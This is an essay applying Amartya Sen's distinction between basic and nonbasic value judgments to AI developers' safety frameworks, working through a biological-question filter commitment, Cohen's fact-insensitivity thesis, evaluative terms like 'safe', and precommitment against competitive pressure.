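# Fixed and revisable AI safety commitments: applying Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and nonbasic judgments

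## Sen's distinction and the safety commitments of AI developers

In 1967 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen divided value judgments into basic and nonbasic ones. A value judgment is a judgment that something is good or bad, or that somebody ought or ought not to do it. It is basic for a person if no change in their beliefs about the facts would make them give it up, and nonbasic if some change would. Many everyday opinions about policy look nonbasic. For example, people favour a speed limit because of the effect they think it has, and would stop supporting it if they learned that it didn't have that effect.

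The companies that build the most capable AI systems make value judgments in public. They publish promises about what they will do with models that could, for example, help somebody build a biological weapon, and some laws now require the largest of these companies to do so. Companies also change these promises, sometimes because they have learned something about their models and sometimes because a promise has become burdensome to keep. An outsider who reads the new version may not be able to tell which. Sen's distinction is useful here because readers who apply it have to look for the facts on which a commitment depends. It does not determine how hard the commitment should be to change, since a company may have good reason to make a commitment hard to change even when the judgment behind it rests on facts.

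Sen was writing about moral philosophy and welfare economics, the branch of economics concerned with whether one state of an economy is better than another. He did not apply the distinction to AI developers, and any faults in that application are not his.

### Robbins on disagreement about ends

*The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (Sen, 1967) argues against Lionel Robbins (1932), an economist at the London School of Economics. Robbins had claimed that "ought" statements differ in kind from "is" statements, and that economics deals only with the latter. When people disagree about means, he wrote, scientific analysis can often help to settle the matter. When they disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live, depending on how much the difference matters and how strong the other side is. For example, he wrote that if two people disagree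 about whether charging interest is moral, and both understand what they are talking about, "there is no room for argument".

Robbins also imagined the economist Ralph Hawtrey locked in a room as secretary to a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. The committee would probably never agree on a report about the ethics of usury. But it might well reach unanimity on what happens when a state regulates the rate of discount, or at worst produce a majority report with Lenin dissenting. Robbins wanted to separate the questions on which people can hope for such agreement from those on which they cannot.

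Robbins thought it desirable for economists to have thought long and widely about ethics. He also believed economics could help people choose between ends by showing them that two things they want are incompatible, as stable prices and stable exchange rates are when conditions change at different speeds in different countries. But he denied that any science could settle the choice once people saw clearly what they were choosing. Many economists hold a cruder view. Philippe Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), reports that they take for granted that only mathematical and factual judgments are open to rational discussion, and names Sen among those who opposed this claim.

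### Basic and nonbasic judgments

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a value judgment is committed to a command. For example, whoever agrees that capital punishment should be abolished must also assent to "Let us abolish capital punishment". Because commands are neither true nor false, facts can seem to have little bearing on them. Sen confined the paper to judgments of Hare's kind and asked how reasons could bear even on those.

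Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes Sen's definition at length. A judgment is basic in a person's system of values if "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions" would lead them to change it, and nonbasic if some revision would.

Sen's first example is a person who holds that a rise in national income, measured at base-year prices, shows that the economic situation has improved. The test is whether they would hold this under all factual circumstances, including one in which the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If they say that this would not be an improvement, their judgment was nonbasic, because it rested on an assumption, perhaps unspoken, about who gets the extra income. By contrast, not killing is a basic judgment for a person who believes that no factual situation could justify killing a human being.

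In another example, a person says that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because of a theory about how money and output together produce inflation. An economist who disputes the theory is giving a legitimate reason against the value judgment, although the theory contains no "ought". The person may then retreat to a more fundamental judgment, that the government should do nothing that leads to inflation. This too may rest on factual beliefs, for instance about what inflation does to savings, and those can be questioned in turn. Putnam quotes Sen as writing that, in this way, one might hope to reach some basic judgments in the end.

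In *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, Amiya Kumar Bagchi (1999) explains that most value judgments combine a ranking of situations from better to worse with a belief about how the world works, and a critic can attack the belief. Bagchi presents Sen's 1967 paper as a challenge to Hume's doctrine that nobody can deduce a value judgment from facts alone. The money supply example does not require rejecting that doctrine, because at every step the facts undermine a value judgment only in combination with another value judgment behind it. A reader who accepts Hume's doctrine can therefore also accept Sen's distinction.

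Sen used the distinction to reply to Robbins, who had treated the morality of interest as a question that argument cannot settle. That follows only if the judgment is basic for both parties, and Sen asked how anyone could be so sure that it is. Suppose one member of the committee condemns interest because he believes that lenders ruin poor borrowers, while another defends it because she believes that nobody would lend to the poor without it. Robbins would call this a disagreement about ends, but a good study of village lending could change either member's mind. Robbins may still be right about any disagreement that remains once the facts are known. Sen argued that people seldom know they have reached that point, and that nobody can conclusively show a judgment to be basic.

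Sen returned to these matters in chapter 5, "Values and Choice", of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Mongin cites that chapter for the case against the view that values are beyond discussion. The book's preface dates the first version of the manuscript to 1966–7, so Sen was working on the book and the paper at about the same time.

Sen defined "basic" relative to a person, so the same sentence can express a basic judgment when one person says it and a nonbasic judgment when another does. The term also does not indicate importance, since a nonbasic judgment can be the most urgent one a person holds. For example, a doctor who would stop prescribing a drug on learning that it did not work may still be fully committed to prescribing it now.

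### Compulsive and noncompulsive judgments

The same paper also distinguishes compulsive from noncompulsive judgments, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between basic and nonbasic ones. Someone who holds a compulsive judgment is committed to acting on it whatever reasons anyone gives against doing so. Sen thought that many value judgments are weaker than this. Someone who holds a noncompulsive judgment in favour of X over Y is committed to choosing X only if no other value judgment gives a reason for choosing Y. For example, a person who judges one thing nicer than another has a reason to choose it, but can pass it over because it costs too much or is out of fashion, without withdrawing the judgment.

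Putnam explains why the pairs differ. A judgment is compulsive if other reasons cannot outweigh it in the person's choice, and basic if no new facts can lead the person to withdraw it. The person who passes over the nicer thing because of its price still judges it to be nicer. In the national income example, however, the person withdraws the judgment that things have improved after learning that the poor have become poorer.

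Either property can occur without the other. Somebody might hold that causing pain is bad under every conceivable set of facts and still let a surgeon operate, because other reasons outweigh the pain. That judgment is basic but noncompulsive. Sen's example of the reverse is utilitarianism, the family of theories that judge acts by how much welfare they produce. In its compulsive forms, the theory's verdict overrides every other reason. According to Putnam, Sen examined the better-known versions in these forms and found that even they are best understood as nonbasic. A person can therefore treat a rule as absolute in every choice and still hold it only because of what they believe about the world.

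An AI company can abandon a safety promise in two ways, which call for different defences. If it releases a model without a promised safeguard because a competitor is about to release first, it has let another reason outweigh the promise, and a critic will ask whether that reason was good enough. If it drops the safeguard because tests have shown that the danger was never there, it has revised the promise. The critic will then ask whether the tests were good enough to justify the revision.

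Neither pair of terms describes a simpler kind of failure. Putnam objects to Hare that people often agree that they should do something and then don't do it. A citizen may sincerely say that she ought to campaign against capital punishment but doesn't feel like politics at the moment. Nothing has outweighed her judgment and no fact has overturned it. A company can also fail to act on a commitment that it still accepts.

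### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit the most severe risks from its models. It is usually built around if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protective measures will be in place, and that it will delay releasing the model, or even developing it further, if the measures are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the idea's early development in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

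The "if" half specifies a capability threshold (Karnofsky calls it a tripwire), the level of a dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect. The "then" half specifies safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. In the primer's main example, a model reaches the threshold when it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model to users only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

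Developers need tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. In the ideal experiment, people of reasonable talent but no relevant expertise would try to make a particular weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers can have volunteers work with a harmless substitute in a laboratory or, at lower cost, ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering such questions is easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails is probably some way from the threshold, while a model that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer and introducing the safeguards when the tests show that the threshold is near.

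When the primer appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have similar ones by the 2025 AI summit in France. The three companies committed themselves to different degrees. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and promised to deploy only those that scored "medium" or below after safeguards were applied. Anthropic set security and deployment measures for each level of capability and promised to pause if it could not meet them, a promise it dropped in February 2026. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and possible safeguards but would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold. All three companies have since rewritten their 2024 frameworks.

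### A commitment with facts inside it

The Carnegie Endowment primer also gives a shorter version of the weapons commitment, which says that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get this help from it. The "must" makes this a value judgment, and a person who did not care about mass killing would have little reason to accept it. But asking a series of questions like those Sen asked about national income soon reveals the beliefs about the world behind it.

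The commitment rests on the belief that would-be attackers lack expert advice, so that a model able to stand in for an expert would greatly increase the number of people who could build such weapons. If novices failed even with an expert's help, because the hard part was manual skill in the laboratory or getting the materials, the developer would probably not make the same commitment, or not with the same urgency. Karnofsky calls this belief a hypothesis. He describes a way to test it without AI, in which novices attempt comparable laboratory tasks while a human expert answers their questions over a messaging service, and notes that the results might show whether the basic picture of the risk is right.

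The developer might not make the same commitment if anyone could get equally good advice from a textbook, which is why the ideal experiment includes a control group. If thieves could copy the weights and strip out the refusals, a promise that covers only consumers would be too weak, so the longer version of the commitment adds the clause about storage. New facts can therefore tighten a commitment as well as loosen it, although people tend to assume they will loosen it.

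The commitment rests on a more general judgment, something like "nobody should put the means of mass killing within reach of people who lack them". That judgment is close to Sen's example of the person who will not accept killing, and many people would probably hold it whatever the facts turned out to be. They reach the if-then commitment by combining it with beliefs about novices, experts, filters and thieves, so the commitment is a nonbasic judgment, though still a respectable one.

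The commitment contains a condition, that the model has reached the threshold, and it also depends on factual premises, such as the belief that advice is what attackers lack. When a test shows that a model falls short of the threshold, the commitment stays unchanged and requires no safeguard yet. When an experiment shows that advice makes no difference to novices, the developer has a reason to revise the commitment itself. A company that announces "the facts have changed" could be referring to either kind of finding.

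Because the most disputed fact is placed in the condition, people who expect dangerous models within months can sign the same commitment as people who expect them in decades or never. Karnofsky counts this among the main attractions of the form. The first group thinks the commitment will soon bring in serious safeguards, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. Robbins's committee could agree about the discount rate but not about usury. Here the parties disagree about a fact and can still agree on what to do if one side turns out to be right. They must also share the remaining premises and agree that the safeguards are worthwhile. Karnofsky says that whether a given commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and in the primer he assumes, for the sake of the example, a version whose benefits exceed its costs.

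The longer form of the commitment also reads as compulsive. A developer that cannot put the safeguards in place should not deploy or even store the model, and the text makes no exception for a competitor's lead or a large contract. The weapons commitment is therefore like the judgments of Sen's compulsive utilitarians, because no other reason can outweigh it while it is in force, but it depends on beliefs that could turn out to be false.

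Facts and values are not always this easy to separate. Putnam's main criticism of the 1967 paper is that Sen still assumed a word like "barbarous" could be split into a description and a separate expression of disapproval. Many words describe and evaluate at once. Mongin gives the example of poverty. Two economists may agree that certain people have enough food, basic schooling and health care, but disagree over whether they are poor, because only one of them thinks that having no more than this is tolerable. "Catastrophically damaging" is a similar phrase. A laboratory cannot determine whether it applies to a weapon that would kill two hundred people, and Karnofsky acknowledges that the balance of costs and benefits depends on which weapons people count. Anyone looking for a framework's factual premises will find phrases like this, and will have to ask both what the company is measuring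 and what it has decided to care about.

A further difficulty is that Sen defined "basic" for a person, whereas the many people in a company may support the same commitment for different reasons. An engineer might support the weapons commitment because she believes that models could turn novices into competent attackers. A director might support it because he thinks it wrong to give a would-be mass murderer any help, even if the help is useless. If good evidence showed that novices gain nothing from a model's advice, the engineer would have a reason to reconsider and the director would not, so the commitment is nonbasic for her but may well be basic for him. Outsiders cannot know which view the company as a whole has taken unless it states its reasons alongside the commitment.

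## How to find the facts a commitment depends on

A company that wants to state its reasons alongside a commitment must first find out what they are. Sen's way of questioning a value judgment yields a procedure with four steps:

1. State the commitment as a judgment that somebody ought or ought not to do something.
2. Ask what would have to be false for the commitment's author to drop it.
3. Suppose that it is false, ask what more general judgment the author would still hold, and put that judgment in place of the original one.
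4. Repeat the last two steps until no change in the facts seems to matter.

The author has to be a person rather than a company. Colleagues may support the same commitment for different reasons, so whoever runs the procedure should question them separately, before any of them hears the others' answers.

Sen's example about the money supply shows how the steps work. When the person in it gives up her theory of inflation, she drops her judgment about money but still thinks the government ought to do nothing that leads to inflation. Sen wrote only that the process may be repeated from there, but it is easy to continue. She might oppose inflation because she believes it erodes the savings of people who cannot protect them. If that belief proved false, she would still hold that the government ought not to let people lose their savings. Asked why that matters, she might say that people need their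 savings in old age, and so arrive at the judgment that nobody ought to be left destitute when they can no longer work.

Another author could start from the same sentence about the money supply, give different answers at every later step, and end at a different judgment, for instance that governments ought not to cheat their creditors. The procedure therefore shows what one particular author's commitment depends on.

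### What counts as an answer

Sen warned of three ways to misread the answers, and Lovera Nieto (2022) illustrates each in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics*. In one dialogue, Jean says that Mary should not eat like a vegetarian. Boris tells him that she is on a vegan diet, and Jean replies that in that case she should not eat like a vegan. Jean has corrected a word but kept his judgment, so the exchange does not show that the judgment is nonbasic. A company also corrects only its wording when it changes "biological questions" to "questions about pathogens" because a biologist found the first phrase too loose.

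In another dialogue, Jean says that people should be allowed to eat as they like. Boris asks whether he would still say so if some diets caused malnourishment. Jean says that he wouldn't, but doubts that such cases are widespread. His judgment is still nonbasic, because he would give it up under that supposition, however unlikely it is. People who draft safety commitments should therefore write down even far-fetched suppositions, since the aim at this stage is to learn what the commitment depends on. They can separately estimate how likely each premise is to fail, to help decide how closely to watch it.

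The last misreading is to mistake a condition in a judgment for a factual premise behind it. Someone who thinks she should wear sunscreen on summer days may admit that she wouldn't bother in winter. This reveals no factual premise, because her judgment never covered winter. She would reveal one by saying that she would stop wearing it in summer if she learned that it doesn't protect the skin. A capability threshold limits when a commitment applies, just as "summer" limits when her judgment does.

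A drafter should also separate facts that would make a commitment pointless from facts that would make it impossible to keep. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, make a similar distinction about the effects of new technology on traditional values. A new machine may make it hard for people to lead a life of free, unroutined work even though they still value it ("object failure"), or people may stop valuing such a life ("value rejection"). If engineers find that they cannot build a promised safeguard, that is object failure. The company still has every reason to want the safeguard, and it cannot cite the engineers' finding as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Nussbaum and Sen think that a reasoned rejection of an old value in the light of new facts deserves respect, but a company can use that defence only if it can name a fact that makes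 the safeguard pointless.

### A filter on biological questions

Suppose a company's safety framework contains the sentence "do not release this model without a filter on biological questions". The filter is a second program that reads users' questions and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that would help someone make a weapon. As a judgment, the sentence becomes "we ought not to release this model without a filter on biological questions".

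When the person who made this judgment is asked what would make her drop it, she thinks first of the filter. If determined users could get round it so easily that it made no difference, she would see no point in requiring it. But she would still object to releasing the model unfiltered, because she thinks the company ought not to release it in any form that gives dangerous biological help to whoever asks. Giving up the premise that the filter works therefore leaves her with a stricter demand than before, since the company may have to withhold the model if it has no working filter.

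This broader judgment depends on the claim that the model helps novices. If novices in a controlled trial did no better with the model than without it, the author would let the model answer. She would still hold that the company ought not to give large numbers of untrained people the ability to make a biological weapon, but she would have learned that this model does not give them that ability.

She might also change her mind if anybody could get the same help from a model that is free to download, because the filter would then protect nobody. Some of her colleagues may disagree because they think the company should not be the one to help a murderer, even if he could easily get help elsewhere. Their commitment to the filter does not depend on whether other models are available.

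The judgment about untrained people depends on the number of likely attackers. An ability that nobody would use to do harm is not dangerous, and the author would have little reason to withhold it. The number doesn't have to be large, since a model may have many millions of users and one successful attack could kill many people. (A later section discusses how small the risk must be before a company may accept it.) If almost nobody with the ability would attempt an attack, the author would fall back on the judgment that the company ought not to expose people to a risk of mass death by releasing a product.

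A colleague then asks what she would say if the unfiltered model were the only way to find a treatment that would save more lives than any attack could take. She might answer that exposing people to mass death would still be bad, but that the treatment outweighs it. In Sen's terms, her judgment would then be noncompulsive, and her answer would not show it to be nonbasic. Or she might answer that there would be nothing wrong with the release in that case, which would mean that her judgment had rested on the assumption that releasing the model saves fewer lives than it endangers. Suppose she gives the second answer and now says that nobody ought to expose people to mass death except to prevent a comparable loss of life. Neither she nor her colleagues can think of a fact that would make her give up this revised judgment.

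| Judgment | Factual premise | Evidence that would overturn the premise |
|---|---|---|
| We ought not to release this model without a filter on biological questions. | The filter stops most dangerous answers, even when users try to get round it. | Testers obtain dangerous answers about as often with the filter as without it. |
| The same judgment | The filter turns away few people with harmless questions. | Usage records show that it refuses a large share of questions from students, doctors and researchers. |
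| We ought not to release this model in a form that gives dangerous biological help to anyone who asks. | The help makes novices much more able to produce a weapon. | In a controlled trial, novices with the model do no better than novices with search engines and textbooks. |
| The same judgment | People cannot easily get equally good help elsewhere. | Testers get the same answers from models that anyone can download. |
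| We ought not to give large numbers of untrained people the ability to make a biological weapon. | Some of them would try to use it. | Studies of past plots and of violent groups show that practically nobody with the ability would make the attempt. |
| We ought not to expose people to a risk of mass death by releasing a product. | The release would save fewer lives than it endangers. | The unfiltered model proves to be the only route to a treatment that saves more lives than an attack could take. |
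| Nobody ought to expose people to mass death except to prevent a comparable loss of life. | None found so far | None found so far |

Some of the evidence in the right-hand column is much easier for a company to get than the rest. Testers can attack a filter as soon as it exists. A trial with novices takes planning, volunteers and a laboratory. Nobody may ever learn how many people would use a weapon if they could make one, because attempts are rare and those who plan them hide it. The company will therefore have to keep relying on that premise without good evidence either way, and should say so.

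The premise about harmless questions leads to a different judgment from the others. If the filter refused half the questions in an ordinary biology course, the author would probably want a narrower one, because she thinks people ought to be able to learn about medicine and living things. This judgment may also survive every supposition her colleagues put to her, and it can conflict with the judgment about mass death. As Lovera Nieto explains, Sen saw that if somebody holds two principles that can conflict, at least one of them must be either nonbasic or noncompulsive. A company that lists both "never expose people to mass death" and "never withhold medical knowledge" as judgments that no fact can change and no other reason can outweigh has therefore misclassified at least one of them.

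### Why nobody can show that a judgment is basic

Sen considered two tests for whether a judgment is basic, both of which Putnam quotes. The simpler test is to ask the person. But no one has had occasion to think through every conceivable set of facts and decide whether any of them would change their mind, so even a sincere answer may be wrong. The other test is to put a series of suppositions to the person, including some that contradict known facts, as the colleague did with the treatment. Sen thought this could establish at most that a judgment is not nonbasic "in any obviously relevant way". He concluded that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

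A judgment is nonbasic if even one supposition would change the author's mind about it. However many suppositions leave a judgment unchanged, it could still be nonbasic, because the next one might change it. Before the colleague mentioned the treatment, no supposition had changed the judgment about releasing a product, and the same is now true of the last judgment in the table.

When a drafter writes "basic" beside a judgment, the word can only mean "no overturning fact found so far". It would be better to write the longer phrase and list the suppositions people tried, with the date. A judgment that two colleagues questioned for an afternoon has passed a much weaker test than one that hostile outsiders have attacked for years, and the label "basic" doesn't show this difference. The label can also encourage the company to treat criticism as a clash of values that leaves nothing to discuss,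 as Robbins did with the morality of interest. Putnam concludes from Sen's paper that in any important disagreement about values "we assume that facts are irrelevant at our peril".

Sen pointed out that a person with only basic judgments would not need to know any facts to answer the moral questions they can answer, and that such people seem to be rare. A drafter who decides that a commitment is basic after one or two questions has probably stopped asking too soon.

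The other half of Sen's conclusion is also less secure in practice than it sounds. An author who says she would drop a commitment if the trial with novices found no effect is predicting her own behaviour. She may be wrong, and she may have a stake in the answer. Once a safeguard has become expensive, the people who have to pay for it will easily think of facts that would release them from it. Their answers are more reliable if someone recorded them when the company adopted the commitment.

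### Cohen on where the questioning ends

The last step of the procedure assumes that the questioning ends. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that it must. He defined a principle as a general directive that tells people what they ought or ought not to do. Johannsen reports in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* that Cohen counted as a fact any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

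Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the three premises of Cohen's argument. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does. Second, the explanation always involves a more ultimate principle, which people could still hold if they came to deny the fact. Third, the series of such principles soon ends with one that rests on no fact. Cohen concluded that every principle that depends on facts reflects one that does not. He claimed this both for a single person's beliefs and for whatever objective truth there may be about principles.

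Cohen's main example was the principle that we should keep our promises. Someone might hold it because people can pursue their projects successfully only when others keep promises to them. That fact supports the principle only if she also believes that we should help people pursue their projects, and she could still believe this if promises turned out to be useless for that purpose. If this belief rests on another fact, we can ask her why that fact matters. Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, notes that Cohen expected this series of questions to end within about five steps.

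According to a commenter on Bertram's post, Cohen disagreed with Sen's 1967 paper in a footnote. But Cohen's main thesis and Sen's conclusion can both be true. Everyone who thinks clearly may hold some principle that rests on no fact, even if nobody can prove that a particular principle is of this kind. Cohen therefore gives a drafter a reason to keep asking which facts a commitment depends on, but no way to tell when they have reached a principle that depends on none.

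Ypi (2012) doubts that the series ends. She compares Cohen's argument with Plato's theory of Forms, in which large things are large because they share in a Form of largeness. If that Form is large too, a further Form seems necessary to explain this, and so on without end. Similarly, if a fact supports a principle only with the help of a deeper principle, one can ask what explains that help. Cohen answered worries of this sort by saying that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many reasons, and that he was asking only why a given fact supports a given principle, a question that doesn't arise for a principle that rests on no fact. Johannsen, in *Explanation and Justification*, adds that Cohen's assumptions don't commit him to saying that every explanation needs a further one. The procedure relies only on a thesis about what people believe, and these replies seem good enough to defend that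 thesis.

*Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* argues instead that all moral principles depend on facts. Principles belong to a web of beliefs, some of them factual, and the most fundamental are those embedded most deeply in it. By Putnam's account, John Dewey also denied that a rational system of values must contain basic judgments. If these views are right, the last judgment in the table has no special status and is merely the one its author would be slowest to give up. The premises above it are the same whether or not it is basic.

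Other critics think Cohen's result is too easy to reach, because anybody can turn a judgment that rests on a fact into one that doesn't by moving the fact into an "if" clause. "We ought to filter this model, because it helps novices" becomes "if a model helps novices, we ought to filter it", which a person can hold whatever any actual model does. Kofman argues that this rewriting is trivial and explains nothing. Thomas Pogge draws a related distinction in *Cohen to the Rescue*, between principles that mention facts and principles that apply only if certain facts hold. He suggests that Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of the first sort, so a principle can rest on no fact in Cohen's sense and still be full of factual detail. Bertram answers the charge of triviality by saying that the most basic principles are likely to be substantive, such as the principle that all beings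 with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern and respect.

The objection matters for safety frameworks because they consist largely of "if" clauses. A company could write that it will filter a model if the model helps novices, no competitor offers the same help, the filter works and the cost is bearable. Hardly any fact would overturn this sentence, but only because the facts it depends on are written into it as conditions. A drafter should take them out and list them as premises. The conditional sentence also gives no reason for filtering anything, whereas the judgment about mass death does.

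If a principle rests on no facts, its defenders cannot use facts to protect it from objections either. Johannsen shows this with an objection to utilitarianism that Cohen analysed. Some people reject the theory because they fear that maximising happiness might one day require slavery, and evidence that this will never happen would satisfy them. Others object that even if slavery did maximise happiness, that would not be a good reason for it, and the same evidence would not answer their objection. Likewise, the person who wrote the filter cannot dismiss the supposition about the life-saving treatment by saying that no such treatment is expected. She has to say what she would think if there were one.

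David Miller objected that principles presuppose facts about what people can do. For example, it makes no sense to demand respect for people's wills unless people can have wills of their own. Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, reports Cohen's reply that the possibility of an action supports requiring it no more than forbidding it, and so supports neither. Rossi is not persuaded, because a fact might partially support several conflicting principles. This dispute matters little to a drafter, provided that they record "we cannot build the filter" and "the filter would be pointless" as different findings.

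Two further objections concern what Cohen's thesis would achieve if it were true. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, hold that the thesis describes the logical structure of principles and does not refute rival accounts of how to justify them. Robert Jubb, as Johannsen reports, argued that a deeper principle can complete an argument without justifying its conclusion, since that principle may itself lack justification. The table has the same limit, because it records only what the author's commitment depends on, and a reader who rejects the judgment at the bottom has no reason to accept the ones above it.

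Rossi accepts that there are true principles that rest on no facts, and that some of them are not trivial, but he argues that they are too indeterminate to settle how we should judge particular political situations. That seems right about the filter. The principle "Nobody ought to expose people to mass death except to prevent a comparable loss of life" does not settle whether this model needs this filter, or whether a competitor's model needs one. The answer depends mostly on the claims about novices, attackers and filters. A company that publishes only its deepest values therefore gives outsiders very little to check.

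Philosophers still disagree about Cohen's thesis. In *Rescuing the Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, Silva da Costa (2024) argues that none of the published criticisms succeeds, though he does not claim to have proved the thesis. A company can use the procedure without waiting for philosophers to agree.

### "Acceptable", "catastrophic" and "safe"

Putnam's objection affects the drafter's work more directly. The procedure puts judgments in one column and facts in another, but Putnam argued that the two cannot always be separated, because many words describe and evaluate at once. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, while a historian may call a king cruel simply to explain why his subjects rebelled. Safety frameworks contain all three kinds of words in Mongin's classification, which Lovera Nieto explains: words that only evaluate, words that both describe and evaluate, and ambiguous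 words that people use sometimes to state facts and sometimes to evaluate.

The word "acceptable" is almost entirely evaluative. Someone who calls a risk acceptable is saying that somebody is willing to put up with it, but not how large it is. If a company promises to release models only when the remaining risk is acceptable, no measurement could contradict that promise unless the company also states a level of risk and says who agreed to it.

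The word "catastrophic" both describes and evaluates, so people who agree on every detail of an attack may still disagree about whether it was catastrophic. Sen held that judgments with descriptive content are always nonbasic, since the description may turn out to be false. Putnam's discussion of "courageous" suggests that this is too simple. People sometimes discover that they have been misapplying the word, and seeing this can take ethical insight rather than a new observation. Likewise, a company may come to think it was wrong about which attacks count as catastrophic without having learned any new fact about weapons.

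The word "safe" is ambiguous. An engineer may mean that the model passed the tests listed in the framework, which is a factual claim. A customer will probably take it to mean that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can switch between these meanings within a paragraph, perhaps without noticing. It is better to write either "the model passed these tests" or "we judge the remaining risk to be acceptable".

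The difficulty also affects the table's column of factual premises, which includes references to "dangerous" answers and the claim that help makes novices "much more able" to produce a weapon. Suppose that in a trial five novices in a hundred succeed without the model and nine succeed with it. One reader will say that the model nearly doubled the success rate, and another that more than nine in ten still failed. They agree about the result but not about whether it overturns the premise. The author can prevent this disagreement by deciding before the trial how large a difference will count as "much more able", and by recording that decision as her own value judgment.

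Putnam objected to treating the distinction between facts and values as a dichotomy into which every statement must fit, not to drawing the distinction at all. He remarked that ordinary distinctions have ranges of application, and that we are not surprised when they fail to apply. Mongin holds that facts and values are inseparable only in some statements. He imagines asking economists which claims are value judgments. Nearly all would say that "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" is one. Most would say that the claim that, by a standard measure of inequality, most countries distribute income less unequally than wealth is not. They would disagree about whether it is a value judgment to say that people with less than five dollars a day live in poverty.

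The entries in a drafter's table would divide in much the same way. Hardly anyone would find a value judgment in "the filter blocked 940 of 1,000 test requests", but many would find one in "the filter stops most dangerous answers", because somebody had to decide which answers were dangerous. For mixed entries like the second, the drafter should record the definition used and the name of the person who chose it. Even the judgment at the bottom of the table needs such a note, because it doesn't define how many deaths count as a mass death or what loss of life is comparable to one.

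## When a commitment that depends on facts should still be binding

A company that has questioned a commitment's author in this way ends up with a table of judgments. Most of them depend on facts, but no known fact would overturn the one at the bottom. An obvious way to use the table is to fix the basic judgments and leave the nonbasic ones open to revision. A company that did this would never have to keep paying for a safeguard after learning that it was useless.

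The rule works badly for the biological filter. The company would fix only the judgment about mass death at the bottom of the table, which doesn't settle whether any particular model needs a filter, and would leave the filter open to revision. Suppose two years later the filter costs millions of dollars a year to run, customers complain about it, and a rival sells a model without one. A trial then finds that the model gives novices only modest help, and managers have to decide whether it still makes novices "much more able" to produce a weapon. Even honest managers will prefer to answer no, and they may drop the filter even though the premise behind it is still true.

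Sen's distinction concerns whether evidence could change a judgment. It doesn't address who will interpret the evidence or what they could gain from a particular interpretation. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, thought it quite likely that AI developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because somebody else was breaking theirs. Painter is the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on their safety frameworks. Anyone who expects such pressure has a reason to fix a commitment now, even if new facts could later justify changing it. This is precommitment, which means limiting one's later choices because one expects to be tempted or pressured to choose badly.

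### Binding a later self

The economist Thomas Schelling asked for a hotel room without a television because he knew that with one he would stay up for the late movie. He would even have paid extra to have the set disconnected. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) contrasts this with booking a ski holiday in summer. The person who books the holiday also chooses for a later self, but she wants that self's tastes to decide, whereas Schelling wanted to frustrate his later self's wish to watch the movie.

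A company that writes a safety framework has reason both to leave decisions to its later managers and to limit their choices in advance. Those managers will have better evidence, from trials and models that don't exist yet. But they will also have a product to sell, which gives them a motive to read that evidence in the product's favor.

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Verbeek (2007) explains that, for Elster, people commit themselves by acting now to reduce their later options. Elster defines commitment this way because he doubts that people can choose against their own preferences. On this view, whatever Ulysses does when he hears the song is what he then prefers, so he needs the rope because he cannot rely on a firm intention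 to sail past. By this standard, a sentence in a safety framework is only an intention unless something makes it hard to delete.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, and the answer is not obvious. Schelling discusses a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, although he begs them not to. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he was judging the case without facing the hot iron himself. He concluded that he had no way of weighing an hour of agony against a life, and that he was just taking the side of the Ahab who wants to live.

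People who write a safety commitment before it requires any sacrifice are in Schelling's position. They are free of the pressure that could distort their successors' judgment, but they also know less about the models and don't bear the burden of keeping the commitment. Their judgment should prevail only where pressure is the likely cause of a mistake. If the likely cause is ignorance of what a new model can do, it is better to trust the later managers.

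### Good values and good information are not enough

A company might hope to avoid the problem by appointing managers who share its founders' values and understand the evidence. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this may not work. Even when everyone agrees on what society wants and policymakers know what their actions will do, choosing the best action at every moment can produce a worse result than following a fixed rule.

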